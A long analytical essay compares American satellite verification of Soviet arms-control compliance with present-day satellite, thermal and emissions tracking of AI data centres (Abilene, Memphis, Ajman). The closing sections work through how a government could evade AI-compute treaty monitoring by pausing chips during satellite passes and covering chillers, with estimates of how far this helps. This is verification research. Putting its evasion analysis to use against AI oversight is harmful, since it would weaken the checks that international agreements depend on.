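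Soviet officials described their secrecy as a national trait. Beaumont quotes an account by the writer Thomas Powers in which they complained that the Americans demanded inspections to embarrass them, and asked the Americans to accept Soviet secrecy as a fact. Powers acknowledged that the complaint might be self-serving. A story about General Ogarkov is better evidence because he had nothing to gain from it. The journalist John Newhouse reported that during SALT I, Ogarkov took an American delegate aside and asked him not to discuss Soviet weapons in front of the Soviet civilians. Ogarkov was keeping information from his own side, so he was not trying to hide a violation from the Americans.

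Several American specialists agreed with the commissioners. Raymond Garthoff, who had served on the SALT I delegation, argued that Soviet military writers had come to accept mutual deterrence. Gloria Duffy, who led a Stanford study of compliance, and Michael Krepon, an arms-control analyst, thought the Soviet government exploited unclear wording more readily than it broke clear limits.

When a government hides things out of habit, concealment is poor evidence that it intends to cheat. But it is not evidence of honesty either, and the habit may even make cheating easier, because nobody will find one more cover unusual.

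### How far a cover should change an analyst's mind

Suppose, for illustration, that an analyst starts by thinking there is a 20 percent chance that a government is cheating. Suppose also that 95 percent of cheats would hide their weapons, and that 90 percent of honest governments with the Soviet habit of secrecy would too. Out of 1,000 such governments, 190 of the 200 cheats would hide their weapons, and so would 720 of the 800 honest ones. Cheats would make up 190 of the 910 governments hiding weapons, or about 21 percent, so seeing a cover would raise the analyst's estimate by only about one percentage point.

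Suppose he sees a sign that he would expect from 60 percent of cheats but only 10 percent of honest governments. It would fit 120 cheats and 80 honest governments, so his estimate rises from 20 to 60 percent. This sign is less common among cheats than a cover is, but it is much better evidence because honest governments rarely show it.

Finding more covers does not help him much. With the first set of numbers, ten covered sites would raise the estimate to about 30 percent if each were independent evidence. But if all ten crews were following one standing order to hide, the covers would not be independent, and the tenth would add almost nothing to the first.

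An analyst would learn more from openness than from secrecy. Only 10 of the 200 cheats would leave their weapons uncovered, compared with 80 of the 800 honest governments, so if he saw no concealment he could lower his estimate of the chance of cheating to about 11 percent.

The calculation may also explain why neither American camp persuaded the other, even if both studied the same photographs. Someone who thought there was a 60 percent chance that the Soviets were cheating would raise that to only about 61 percent after seeing a cover.

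The result depends heavily on how many honest governments would hide their weapons. If only half would, a cover would raise the original 20 percent to about 32 percent. The Soviet record supports a high estimate, because the armed forces were hiding missile sites in 1961 and went on hiding tanks, radars and other equipment that no agreement limited.

### Signs that honest secrecy would not explain

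Habit could explain the secrecy, because in the 1970s the Soviets did not hide only what a treaty limited. Their crews covered spare missiles and switched off air-defence radars, which was lawful, and also covered a silo conversion that the Americans wanted to measure. Units all over the country had orders to put lawful equipment under a roof before a satellite passed, so doing the same with SS-16 equipment is weaker evidence of cheating than it seems by itself.

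The SS-25's telemetry is a harder case. SALT II let each side test and deploy only one new type of light ICBM. The Soviets already had the SS-24, and said the SS-25 was a modernised version of the old SS-13. To qualify, it had to be within 5 percent of the SS-13 in size, launch weight and throw-weight (roughly the load a missile can deliver). American analysts needed telemetry to check the weights, but the Soviets encrypted it.

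But the White House also complained that Soviet encryption of missile telemetry was "almost total", so the Soviets were not singling out the data that would settle the SS-25 dispute. This weakens the argument that they encrypted it to hide that violation in particular, although a careful cheat would encrypt everything too. SALT II banned encryption that impeded verification, whatever its motive, so this doesn't excuse the Soviets.

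Concealment that begins after a treaty is signed should also count as stronger evidence of an intent to cheat than older concealment, provided that nothing else changed at the same time. But other things had changed before concealment increased in 1974. HEXAGON had begun flying in 1971, so the Soviets had a better camera to hide from. They also had new missiles to hide. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008) reports that the first Soviet ICBM with several independently aimed warheads entered service in 1974, and two more followed in 1975. A habitually secretive army would probably have used more covers in those years even without a treaty.

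The Soviet Union hid the SS-24 and SS-25 launchers after 1979, when it had just promised not to conceal the link between a missile and its launcher during tests. This is stronger evidence of an intent to cheat, but it also has a military explanation. A mobile missile survives by avoiding recognition, and an enemy who has studied its launcher at a test range will recognise it more easily in a forest. The Soviets may have valued that protection more than the promise, and so broken the rule deliberately without aiming to conceal extra missiles.

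The American accounts differ most on whether the Soviet Union persisted after a complaint, which would be a sign of intent to cheat. Robert Buchheim, Graybeal's successor, had been satisfied with the outcome of every American complaint under SALT I. The Reagan Library's *GAC (General Advisory Committee on Arms Control and Disarmament) Report*, a set of declassified pages from the committee's study, takes the opposite view. The committee wrote that the United States had rarely stopped a breach it had verified, citing the removal of Soviet missiles from Cuba in 1962 as a notable exception.

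Buchheim was referring to eight disputes in one commission up to 1979, when both governments wanted a new treaty, whereas the committee covered a quarter of a century and included chemical and biological weapons. By the time it finished, the United States had declined to ratify SALT II and relations were much worse, so Moscow had less to gain by giving way. Soviet persistence in the 1980s is still evidence of bad faith, but it is weaker evidence of what Soviet leaders had intended when they signed.

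### What the Soviet papers show

Since 1991 historians have been able to check some American estimates against Soviet records. Podvig used the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a Soviet official who worked on the missile programmes. The papers, now at the Hoover Institution, include a table of the ICBM force by type and year. It gives a total of 1,416 missiles for 1978, while American estimates from that time put the number of silo-based ICBMs at about 1,400. The table covers the whole force, so the close match is good evidence that the Soviets had no large hidden force of ICBMs.

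The Americans had more trouble estimating the number of warheads. In some intelligence projections, the Soviet ICBM force would carry as many as 14,000 by the mid-1980s. The 1985 entries in Kataev's table add up to about 6,450.

American analysts also overestimated the missiles' accuracy, which had become central to the argument about Soviet intentions. Accurate warheads can destroy missile silos, so many Americans took better accuracy as a sign that Moscow wanted to be able to strike first. The analysts estimated that half the warheads from the improved Soviet missiles that appeared in the late 1970s would land within 220 to 280 metres of their targets. Soviet test records show a radius of about 400 metres, and Soviet planners used 350 to 400.

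The difference greatly affects a missile's chance of destroying a silo. If *R* is the distance at which a warhead can destroy a silo and *C* is the accuracy radius, that chance is 1 − 0.5^(*R*²/*C*²). With an invented *R* of 300 metres, a missile accurate to 250 metres would destroy the silo 63 percent of the time, and one accurate to 400 metres 32 percent of the time. Podvig calculates that in 1991 the Soviet force had barely reached the silo-destroying capability that American intelligence had credited it with ten years earlier.

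Soviet secrecy about these tests may have contributed to the American mistake. If so, the secrecy hid a weakness and helped provoke an American build-up. That fits habitual secrecy better than a deliberate plan, because a government weighing the consequences might have let the Americans see how inaccurate its missiles were.

Podvig also describes a dispute among Soviet leaders around 1970 that insiders called the "small civil war". One option was to keep a large force of vulnerable missiles, useful mainly for striking first. The other, which they chose, was to build better protected missiles that could survive an attack and retaliate. Senior officers interviewed after the Cold War also denied having sought a first-strike force. Retired officers have a reason to describe their old plans as defensive, but in this case the technical records support their account.

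Development of the SS-19 began in 1970, two years before the Soviet delegation refused to accept an American definition of a heavy missile. The delegation was evidently protecting the SS-19. Sullivan was therefore right that Moscow had kept something important from the Americans. But Moscow had openly rejected the definition, and the missile did not break the agreement as signed. As Graybeal described, the Soviets made sure that the text allowed what they already planned to build.

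SALT II looks worse, because Soviet leaders already had two new ICBMs in development when they signed a treaty in 1979 that allowed them one. Work on the RT-23, which led to the SS-24, began in 1976, and work on the SS-25 began in 1977. Design work was lawful, and they may have hoped that the Americans would accept the SS-25 as a modernisation. The treaty was also due to expire at the end of 1985, the year the SS-25 entered service. But Soviet leaders must have known that the SS-25 might cause trouble, and they began flight-testing it almost three years before the treaty was due to expire. Of the missile cases, this comes closest to the committee's charge that Moscow signed treaties it was planning to violate.

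The same papers make the SS-16 more puzzling. Kataev's data give the date 1976, when regiments at Plesetsk went on duty with the missile, according to Russian accounts. But the date is in brackets, which Podvig uses for systems that the Soviets never deployed. His table of the ICBM force leaves the missile out. The regiments may have held it on trial without the government formally accepting it into service, which would explain why the records disagree. If so, the committee was wrong to describe the missile as simply "deployed", although the Americans had good reason to be suspicious.

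### Biological weapons

The committee was right about biological weapons. The Soviet Union signed the convention banning them in April 1972, six weeks before the SALT agreements, but secretly kept a large weapons programme going for the rest of its existence. When anthrax escaped from a military plant at Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed more than 60 people, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992 that the programme had continued in breach of the convention.

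In the pages released by the Reagan Library, the committee accused the Soviets of expanding their biological weapons facilities between signing the convention and ratifying it in 1975. It also named research, production and storage sites at Sverdlovsk and Zagorsk. Such an expansion would be strong evidence of an intent to cheat, because a government that intends to give up a weapon has little reason to build more plants for it. Secrecy is weaker evidence, because a government might guard a lawful vaccine laboratory just as closely as an unlawful one.

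The programme is a counter-example to Graybeal's belief that the Soviets would not sign an agreement they planned to cheat on. His list of the drawbacks of cheating helps to explain why they did. The convention provided for no inspections, which the Soviet ambassador Roshchin had dismissed in 1970 because they would require "controllers in every laboratory". A biological weapon needs no silo or long-range flight test, and the equipment for growing bacteria can fit inside an ordinary-looking building. The Soviets could therefore cheat with much less risk and delay than if they had tried to hide a few hundred missiles.

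An American who knew all this in 1979 would have had good reason to trust Moscow less on missiles too. But he would have learned more about the missiles from the silo count, which Soviet records have since confirmed.

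## What satellites show of AI data centres: Abilene, Memphis and Ajman

Researchers outside government now track AI data centres much as the CIA tracked missile silos. They buy commercial satellite pictures, compare those taken on different dates, and look for equipment these buildings need. Their work is easier than the CIA's because most owners aren't hiding their data centres. Many issue press releases and file detailed permits, which the researchers can compare with the pictures.

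Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute, does the most detailed public tracking of AI data centres. Its *Methodology* explains how researchers find a site, work out what the builders have finished, and estimate the site's computing capacity. One of its best-documented examples is Stargate Abilene, a campus of eight buildings in Texas. The data centre developer Crusoe built the campus, Oracle owns the chips, and OpenAI uses them.

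### Finding the site and dating the buildings

The researchers didn't have to search for Abilene, because they already had it in an older database of chip clusters. They hear of most sites from company announcements, the news, other databases or social media. Sometimes they know only the county. For example, after reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they looked through satellite pictures until they saw a large area of newly cleared land. They then compared the buildings there with an Amazon data centre they had identified in Indiana, much as American analysts had compared new silos with the test silos at Tyuratam.

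From above, a data centre can look like any other large, flat-roofed building, so the researchers look for a combination of cooling units on the roof or along the walls, rows of backup generators, and a substation connecting the site to the grid. In China the substation is often indoors. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* adds that a building with only lorries and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse. Its author, a trained imagery analyst who had also worked on Epoch's project, doubted that analysts could reliably find data centres without some idea of where to look.

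Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites provide frequent free pictures with pixels 10 metres across, sharp enough to show cleared land and new roofs. For smaller details, Epoch AI buys pictures from companies such as Airbus and Vantor. Its *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* dates the first land clearing to the end of May 2024 and reports that Building 1's chillers were in place by late June 2025. On 26 September 2025, cars stood in neat rows beside Building 1, while trucks and construction machinery were still around Building 2. Crusoe announced four days later that the first phase was live. Epoch AI took Building 2's start date of 24 December from a state filing, and a picture from January was consistent with it.

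Satellite images are less useful once the roof and chillers are in place, because technicians still have to install and test the chips inside. At Abilene, Buildings 3 and 4 looked complete on 24 March 2026, although fewer cars were parked outside them than outside the first two. On 17 April, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) reported that 0.6 gigawatts was operational, assuming that all four buildings were running. Five days later, Oracle posted that the figure was 200 megawatts, enough for only two. In response, Epoch AI halved its estimate to about 0.3 gigawatts, including cooling, and moved the start of Buildings 3 and 4 to late May, according to its *Changelog*.

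The current estimate has a similar weakness, because a quarter of it is a forecast. In its November 2026 entry, Epoch AI credits all eight buildings with 824 megawatts of IT power, which is power for the computing equipment alone. Oracle told investors on 10 September that it had delivered six buildings, with 618 megawatts. The latest high-resolution picture dates from late July, when the last two had roofs but nobody had confirmed that they were running. Epoch AI assumed that Building 8 would take as long as Building 3 had taken from a similar stage, which it put at seven months. That gives a start in early November, but only if Building 3 started in April. Epoch AI now dates Building 3's start to late May, which would move Building 8's to about 18 November.

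A satellite picture can sometimes show that a building is running. Epoch AI's *Meta Eagle Mountain* treats coloured marks on many of the cooling fans as strong evidence that two buildings are in use. Many satellites record each colour at a slightly different moment, so a turning blade appears in several places and leaves coloured marks. In a picture of Meta's Huntsville site, only a few fans had these marks, and Epoch AI's *Meta Huntsville* lists no working capacity there.

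### Estimating power from fans

Jean-Stanislas Denain, a senior researcher at Epoch AI, said in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that the team can count a site's cooling equipment but often has little other information about its power. The team estimates power from that equipment, then computing and cost from power.

At Abilene the cooling units are rectangular boxes with 24 fans each, which the researchers recognised as air-cooled chillers. They need pixels of 30 centimetres or less to count the fans. HEXAGON's coarser pictures might have shown the boxes but probably not the fans. Using the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, the researchers worked out how a unit's capacity depends on the number and diameter of its fans and the floor space it takes up. They then calculate:

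IT power = capacity per unit × number of units / cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. They multiply IT power by about 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for others to get the site's total power, including cooling. They calculated that 121 air-cooled chillers at Colossus 2, a site in Memphis, could support 200 megawatts, or about 1.65 megawatts each. With chillers of the same size, a 103-megawatt building at Abilene would need about 62.

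Product specifications suggest that the true cooling capacity could be half the estimate or double it, depending on how the owner runs the equipment. The errors have been smaller in practice. At a Google site in Omaha, seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each gave an estimate of 210.5 megawatts, and a permit listed a water flow that converts to about 212. At sites where the researchers had another estimate of power, the model gave between 77 and 118 percent of it. But they had adjusted the model to fit such cases, so the agreement overstates its accuracy. According to Epoch AI, about four in five estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so a site estimated at 100 megawatts probably has a true value between about 71 and 140.

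Misidentifying equipment can cause a much larger error. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the researchers mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. They might not have noticed the mistake if the result had been plausible. The model does not cover Amazon's standard buildings, which can each house tens of thousands of chips but have no obvious fans outside.

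Abilene's total power is more certain because the researchers had six estimates of it, some from direct reports and some from their cooling and chip models. These ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and the researchers settled on 147. Crusoe had separately reported 103 megawatts of IT power per building, and six times that is the 618 megawatts Oracle gave its investors.

### From power to chips

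No satellite can see the chips. At Abilene, Crusoe disclosed that each building would have 50,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Without a disclosure, the researchers estimate the number from the power:

number of chips = IT power / (power per chip × 1.74)

The factor of 1.74 covers the memory, ordinary processors, networking and other equipment that the chips need. For 103 megawatts and 50,000 chips, the formula gives about 1,180 watts per chip.

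The researchers then convert the total into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same total peak speed. They count one H100 as 1.979 × 10¹⁵ eight-bit operations a second. On this measure, each Abilene building has about 127,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly 2.5 per chip, and the whole campus has about 1.02 million.

At many sites the researchers don't know the type of chip either. They infer it from what the owner was buying about three months before the building opened. This is probably the weakest step. On 6 November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* recorded a 45 percent cut in the estimated computing at a Huawei site in Wuhu, China, from 97,000 H100-equivalents to 53,000, because the researchers had revised the mix of chips. The power estimate barely changed, from 199 to 197 megawatts. A treaty would depend on this step if it limited computing, but not if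 it limited power.

A picture may not show what a building is for, either. In April 2026 the researchers removed five buildings and a large tent from their count at Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio. An industry expert had told them that the tent was not for AI and the buildings did not hold the chips they had assumed. Their projection for the finished site fell from 1.2 million to 1.0 million H100-equivalents.

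### Memphis: turbines and a gigawatt claim

Elon Musk's company xAI ran about 200,000 chips at Colossus, its first AI data centre in Memphis. The Federation of American Scientists used the site to test how much an analyst could identify from above. The analyst picked out the main building by its size, white roof and central position, and found cooling towers, chillers and three substations around it.

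The local utility had published a satellite picture that labelled two of the substations, one with a capacity of 8 megawatts and the other 150. The third was about the same size as the larger one, so the analyst inferred that its capacity was also 150 megawatts. The utility's plans supported this and gave a total supply of 300 megawatts. Epoch's calculations for the site ranged from about 200 to 500 megawatts, so the utility's figures narrowed the estimate.

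According to the Federation, xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines at the site, but by April 2025 photographs taken from a chartered aircraft showed 35. After public complaints xAI began removing the extra ones, and in July it received approval for 15 permanent turbines. A satellite picture from 19 October shows 12. The Federation thought satellite pictures would have revealed the extra turbines too, which seems right, since the October count came from a satellite.

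On 17 January 2026, Musk announced that his second site, Colossus 2, was operational as the world's first gigawatt training cluster. Satellite pictures suggested that it had only 350 megawatts of cooling, according to *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*, from the technology site 3DTested. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* lists 239 megawatts of IT power for that month.

The lower figures also fit a stock-market filing by SpaceX, whose AI business now owns the site. SpaceX describes the first cluster as about 110,000 chips drawing 210 megawatts, close to the 200 that the researchers had calculated from the chillers. For June 2026, the filing's figures imply 946 megawatts of IT power, compared with estimates of about 850 from the cooling equipment and about 900 from the gas turbines. The agreement is encouraging, but it was not a blind test, because the researchers had the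 filing when they wrote the current entry.

### Ajman: steel structures that were not there

In October 2024 Khazna, an Emirati data centre company, announced a 100-megawatt facility at Ajman, with 20 halls of 5 megawatts each. The Federation's analyst compared the company's statements with a series of satellite pictures. One from 3 May 2024 already showed two fenced construction yards, but nobody could have told from it that they were for a data centre. Khazna said on 15 October that it had broken ground, and a Sentinel-2 picture from the day before supported this. It showed the outline of the site and a dark line across it, which a sharper picture later showed to be a road.

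On 21 April 2025 Khazna reported that the "steel structures" were complete. A picture from 3 April shows that the builders had not finished the foundations at the eastern end. They still seemed to be laying concrete slabs in late May and June, and part of the eastern end was still bare on 22 August. The Federation allowed that Khazna might have meant something else by "steel structures", but on the ordinary meaning the announcement was at least four months early.

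Khazna at first also said that the facility would be operational by the third quarter of 2025. The Federation thought this too fast, because most data centres take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning. By April 2025 Khazna had set the date for the first phase at December 2026, 26 months after the original announcement, which fits the pictures much better. A company has a reason to sound ahead of schedule when it wants customers, but a government under a treaty limit might prefer to make a site sound further from completion than it was.

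### Where the heat goes

A thermal camera could help determine whether a finished building is running, the question that led to the error at Abilene. Nearly all the electricity a data centre uses becomes heat. A building that uses 100 megawatts and covers 50,000 square metres produces about 2,000 watts of heat per square metre, twice what strong midday sun delivers. The roof would have to be at about 180 degrees Celsius to radiate this much heat in mild weather.

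The roof stays much cooler because air or liquid carries the heat from the chips to chillers or cooling towers, which are usually outside. Air-cooled equipment would have to move about 8,000 cubic metres of air a second to remove 100 megawatts, if it warmed the air by 10 degrees. A cooling tower could remove the same amount of heat by evaporating about 40 litres of water a second. With typical insulation and a 10-degree difference between inside and outside, a roof of 50,000 square metres would lose perhaps 150 kilowatts, less than 0.2 percent of the 100 megawatts.

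A thermal camera mainly detects radiation from surfaces, not from the warm air above them, so the best places to look are the cooling equipment and the transformers. A large roof may be warm only because the sun has heated it.

### What thermal satellites can resolve

The British company SatVu launched HotSat-2, which takes thermal pictures with pixels 3.5 metres across, on 30 March 2026. SatNews' *SatVu Initiates Commercial Operations for HotSat-2 Thermal Satellite* (2026) reported that it entered commercial service in June. A building 250 metres by 200 would fill about 4,000 of its pixels, compared with about 56 in the 30-metre thermal data that Hydrosat (2026) sells and five in the 100-metre thermal pictures from the American Landsat satellites. SatVu's chief executive, Anthony Baker, said in The National's *Heat-tracking satellite can see inside conflict zone buildings* (2026) that his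 company can see a vehicle, while Landsat and its European counterpart can see a building.

At this resolution a row of working chillers should appear as a warm stripe, but an analyst could not count the fans on each chiller. A chiller 2.5 metres wide is narrower than a pixel, so its heat blends with that of the cooler ground beside it. If a hot surface covers a quarter of a pixel and is 20 degrees warmer than the ground in the rest, the pixel looks only about 5 degrees warmer than the ground alone.

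HotSat-2 is also better at comparing temperatures than at measuring them. As *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) explains, satellites that measure sea temperature compare two infrared wavelengths, near 11 and 12 micrometres, to correct for water vapour in the air. HotSat-2 works at about 3.7 to 5 micrometres and cannot make that correction. An analyst could use it to tell which of two groups of chillers was warmer, but would have trouble converting the image into megawatts.

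SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026), written to attract investors, claims that the company's infrared images often reveal a new data centre starting up days or weeks before the public announcement. The company also offers round-the-clock monitoring "regardless of weather", but thick cloud blocks infrared light, and a single satellite in low orbit can't watch a site continuously.

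Its main example is a picture of a bitcoin mine at Rockdale, Texas. SatVu (2025) released it that December as a view of "near-real-time activity", with some chillers and transformers warm and other parts of the site dormant. But according to the European Space Agency (ESA), the company's first satellite had stopped working in December 2023, and HotSat-2 had not yet launched, so the picture must have been about two years old. It is still useful evidence, because a bitcoin mine, like an AI data centre, is a large building full of chips that run at high power.

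HotSat-2's early published examples are of energy sites. SatVu's *Hot or Not* shows a new gas-liquefaction unit in the United States with no heat on 3 May 2026, then with active cooling and hot exhausts on 9 July. An analyst would look for the same kind of change at a data centre, though the air leaving the chillers there is much cooler than turbine exhaust.

Independent tests are limited. In a poster for the NASA-funded group HAQAST (2025), Daniel Friedland and Tracey Holloway used Landsat pictures from the first half of 2022 to examine a data centre in Atlanta. The building was visibly warmer than its surroundings, but they did not compare it with an idle building of the same kind, so the sun may have caused some of the difference. University researchers also tested the first HotSat on nuclear sites. According to Stanford HAI's *Thermal Satellite Imagery for the Detection and Monitoring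 of Nuclear Weapons* (2024), the satellite's pictures helped confirm that a dormant North Korean reactor had probably restarted. The Federation of American Scientists listed thermal pictures of working data centres as a subject for future research.

Drones have produced more direct results. The monitoring company SynMax flew one with a thermal camera over a data centre at Red Oak, Texas, on 21 January 2026. Its *Beyond the Visual* reports that a 52-megawatt unit was already running, while a commercial database listed it as under construction until the end of February. SynMax also used a drone to confirm that Abilene's first two units were operational. Its *Vulcan Weekly Research* says satellite pictures can't prove that a unit is operational. This contradicts SatVu, but each company is selling its own method. A government that kept inspectors out would presumably keep drones out too.

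### How much of the world's computing the researchers track

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) covered 13 American sites in November 2025 that held about 15 percent of the world's AI computing. Epoch AI's latest directory covers 96 sites with a combined IT power of 15.1 gigawatts. The organisation estimates that its database included 45 percent of the world's AI computing as of 6 November 2026, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 78 percent. The range is wide partly because it has to estimate the world total from chip sales.

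The missing computing is not necessarily hidden, because many older and smaller sites are outside Epoch AI's scope. According to *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, Epoch AI mostly includes sites that opened in 2024 or later and will use at least about 100 megawatts when finished, with a lower threshold outside the United States.

The 45 percent figure also does not measure how well satellites alone would find data centres, because the researchers learned of many sites from companies, reporters and officials. Searching without such leads would be slow. Stanford HAI estimated in 2024 that a human analyst could review about 100 square kilometres of high-resolution pictures a day. At that rate, one analyst would need 80,000 working days to search an area the size of the mainland United States, roughly 8 million square kilometres. Analysts could search coarse pictures first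 and then examine only the likely sites in detail, as the Americans did with CORONA and GAMBIT. Software might also help, but the Federation considered automated detection of data centres "primarily conceptual at present".

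## Timing, covers and decoys applied to AI data centres

Most of the data centres that Epoch AI and the Federation of American Scientists studied had owners who didn't mind being noticed. A treaty would also have to work against a government that was hiding something. Researchers who write about verifying AI agreements expect satellites to help, but they have hardly tested them against timing, covers and decoys, the three methods Soviet forces relied on most.

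### What researchers claim for satellites

Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, reviewed ten ways of detecting a violation and listed remote sensing first among those that a government can use without the other side's consent. They thought commercial satellites could identify cooling units and the movement of computing equipment, and they called infrared imaging "particularly promising" for finding concealed data centres. They argued that chips give off a lot of heat, which is difficult to mask, so a thermal camera could pick out a large site even if a cover hid its equipment. But they acknowledged that a government might disguise a data centre as something else that uses a lot of energy, such as a power plant.

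Scher and Thiergart (2024), in a longer survey, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, were more doubtful about ordinary satellite pictures. They thought satellites could detect the construction of a data centre but were unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from others, and might even struggle to tell a data centre from another industrial building, except perhaps by its cooling. Thermal pictures might show which sites were in use, because chips run constantly and a working data centre may stay within a narrow range of temperatures all day.

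The difference in temperature between a data centre's outdoor cooling equipment and its surroundings should stay fairly steady, and an analyst would see it best at night. The equipment itself gets hotter when the air does. Hardly any of the data centre's heat leaves through the roof, which warms up in the sun and cools at night like any other roof.

Scher and Thiergart rated both kinds of satellite imaging as highly feasible within a year, by which they meant only that they knew of no major technical obstacle. They assumed a political effort like the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, and they had low confidence in most of their ratings. The only earlier work they cited for thermal imaging was the paper by Wasil and colleagues, so the two surveys are not independent evidence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) claims more modestly that visible and infrared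 images could help find hidden sites, especially if inspectors could then visit them.

The most direct test of ordinary pictures is a program that AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer wrote in 2025 to recognise data centres in them. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), the program found every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100 chips. It missed all four smaller ones, the largest of which was 3.2 megawatts.

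Cooling equipment may explain a threshold at about this size. A 10-megawatt data centre can fit into 2,000 square metres, but it needs a row of cooling towers or large chillers. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones, so a small building with several towers looks odd.

Koopmanschap and Barten warn that this is a single analysis and that their estimate assumes nobody is deliberately hiding the site. They also give no false-alarm rate. If the program wrongly flagged one building in 1,000, a search of a million buildings would produce 1,000 false alarms.

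Wasil and colleagues left the testing of concealment to future work. They proposed exercises on paper in which one team thinks up ways to hide a data centre and another tries to detect it. Amrom Katz had suggested similar contests between hiders and finders in 1961, but his would have used real sites and satellites.

### Timing: what an owner could stop during a pass

A Soviet crew that knew when a satellite was coming could push a missile trailer into a shed. A data centre can't be moved out of sight, so its owner could schedule only the activity there around satellite passes, mainly deliveries and when the chips run.

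Deliveries are the easier of the two to hide. A lorry can unload between satellite passes, and a crate of chips looks like any other crate. The suggestion that satellites could spot computing equipment being moved is therefore doubtful if the owner knows when they pass overhead.

Pausing the chips would hide less. The building, chillers, generators and substation would still be visible from a satellite, and only the turning fans and some of the heat would disappear. The pause would not be suspicious in itself, because large training runs stop often. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, the cluster had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours, according to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*. Operators save their progress as they go and restart from the last saved point.

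The computing time lost depends on how many satellite passes the owner wants to avoid. One 30-minute pause a day would take up about 2 percent of the running time, while twenty pauses would take ten hours, or 42 percent. A training run that needs 100 days of computing would take 102 days with one daily pause and 171 with twenty. To finish in 100 days despite twenty daily pauses, the owner would need 71 percent more chips, along with more power and cooling equipment that a satellite could see.

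Epoch AI estimates that computing equipment costs about $26 billion per gigawatt, so a 100-megawatt site would have about $2.6 billion worth. Losing 42 percent of the running time is like leaving $1.1 billion of that equipment switched off. Pausing once a day is like leaving about $54 million of it switched off, which a government might well accept.

A half-hour pause would not be long enough for everything to cool, however. Once an object stops receiving heat, its temperature difference from the surroundings shrinks roughly as e^(−*t*/*τ*), where *t* is the time since the heat stopped and *τ* is a time constant that depends on the object. The time constant is minutes for the thin metal fins of a chiller, but several hours for a large transformer, which contains many tonnes of steel, copper and oil.

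Suppose a transformer is 30 degrees warmer than the air and has a time constant of three hours. It would still be about 25 degrees warmer after half an hour and would take almost seven hours to fall to 3 degrees. Hiding this heat from one pass a day would therefore take up about 29 percent of the running time instead of 2 percent. If the passes came every six hours, the site could never restart. A transformer also stays slightly warm whenever it is connected to the grid, even if nothing is drawing power from it. An analyst who found warm transformers beside cold chillers might suspect a recent pause, though a site on standby could look similar.

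Avoiding satellite passes has become harder since the 1970s. The American film satellites had two main types of orbit and needed daylight and clear skies. Imaging radar works at night and through cloud, which leaves a construction crew far fewer unobserved hours. It shows shapes and metal, not heat, so it could not reveal whether chips were running.

Commercial satellites also belong to many companies and fly in many orbits, and anyone can order a picture. If ten of them each came within range twice a day, the data centre's owner would have twenty passes to deal with, and he couldn't know which satellites had been asked to photograph his site. At present this applies mainly to satellites with ordinary cameras or radar. HotSat-2 is a single thermal satellite, so the owner would need far fewer pauses to avoid its sharp thermal pictures. A future fleet of thermal satellites could impose the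 42 percent loss.

Electricity records would reveal a timed pause more reliably. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a data centre's demand as high, continuous and nearly flat. Anyone with the records could check whether sharp drops coincided with satellite passes. A site idle 2 percent of the time for ordinary reasons would be idle during about one pass in 50, so ten idle passes in a row would be hard to explain as chance. But a monitor could get these records only with the utility's cooperation or, as Wasil and colleagues suggest, by espionage.

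A site with its own gas turbines also emits nitrogen dioxide, which can be measured from orbit. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (2026) measured the gas around the power plant at Colossus 2 using TEMPO, a NASA instrument that observes North America from geostationary orbit. The researchers rotated the observations to a common wind direction so that the plume lined up, and averaged them over two weeks. They then subtracted the average pattern for December 2024 to June 2025, before the turbines arrived. They calibrated the method by comparing its estimates for seven other power plants with readings from monitors at those plants.

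This is better evidence than most claims about heat, because the researchers checked it against known emissions. Timing would do little to defeat it, since TEMPO observes throughout the day and a daily half-hour pause would lower a two-week average by only about 2 percent. But the method works for turbines without equipment that removes nitrogen oxides from the exhaust, and a site that takes its power from the grid has no such plume. The method also can't show whether the burning gas is powering a data centre or a factory.

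### Covers: hiding the work or hiding the heat

A cover hinders monitoring most during construction, when satellites have the most to see. The Federation of American Scientists found ordinary satellite pictures better for tracking construction than for watching a finished data centre, where vehicles may be the only things that change. The foundations can suggest how many rows of computer racks a hall will hold, and later pictures show the chillers.

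A large temporary roof could hide the layout and the chillers as crews installed them, but the cleared land, new roads, power line and the roof itself would still be visible. Free Sentinel-2 images would be enough to show that something large was under construction. Radar might show more if the cover were dry fabric, which lets much of the signal through, but a solid roof would block most of it.

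Covering the cooling equipment would make the analyst's power estimate much less precise. With a count of that equipment, Epoch AI's estimates are usually within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Without one, the analyst might have to rely on floor area. Khazna planned 100 megawatts on 100,000 square metres at Ajman, or 1 kilowatt per square metre, while the small site that Koopmanschap and Barten describe uses about 5. If both densities are possible, a covered site of 100,000 square metres could have anywhere from 100 to 500 megawatts. Under a limit of, say, 200 megawatts per site, the analyst could not tell whether the owner was complying.

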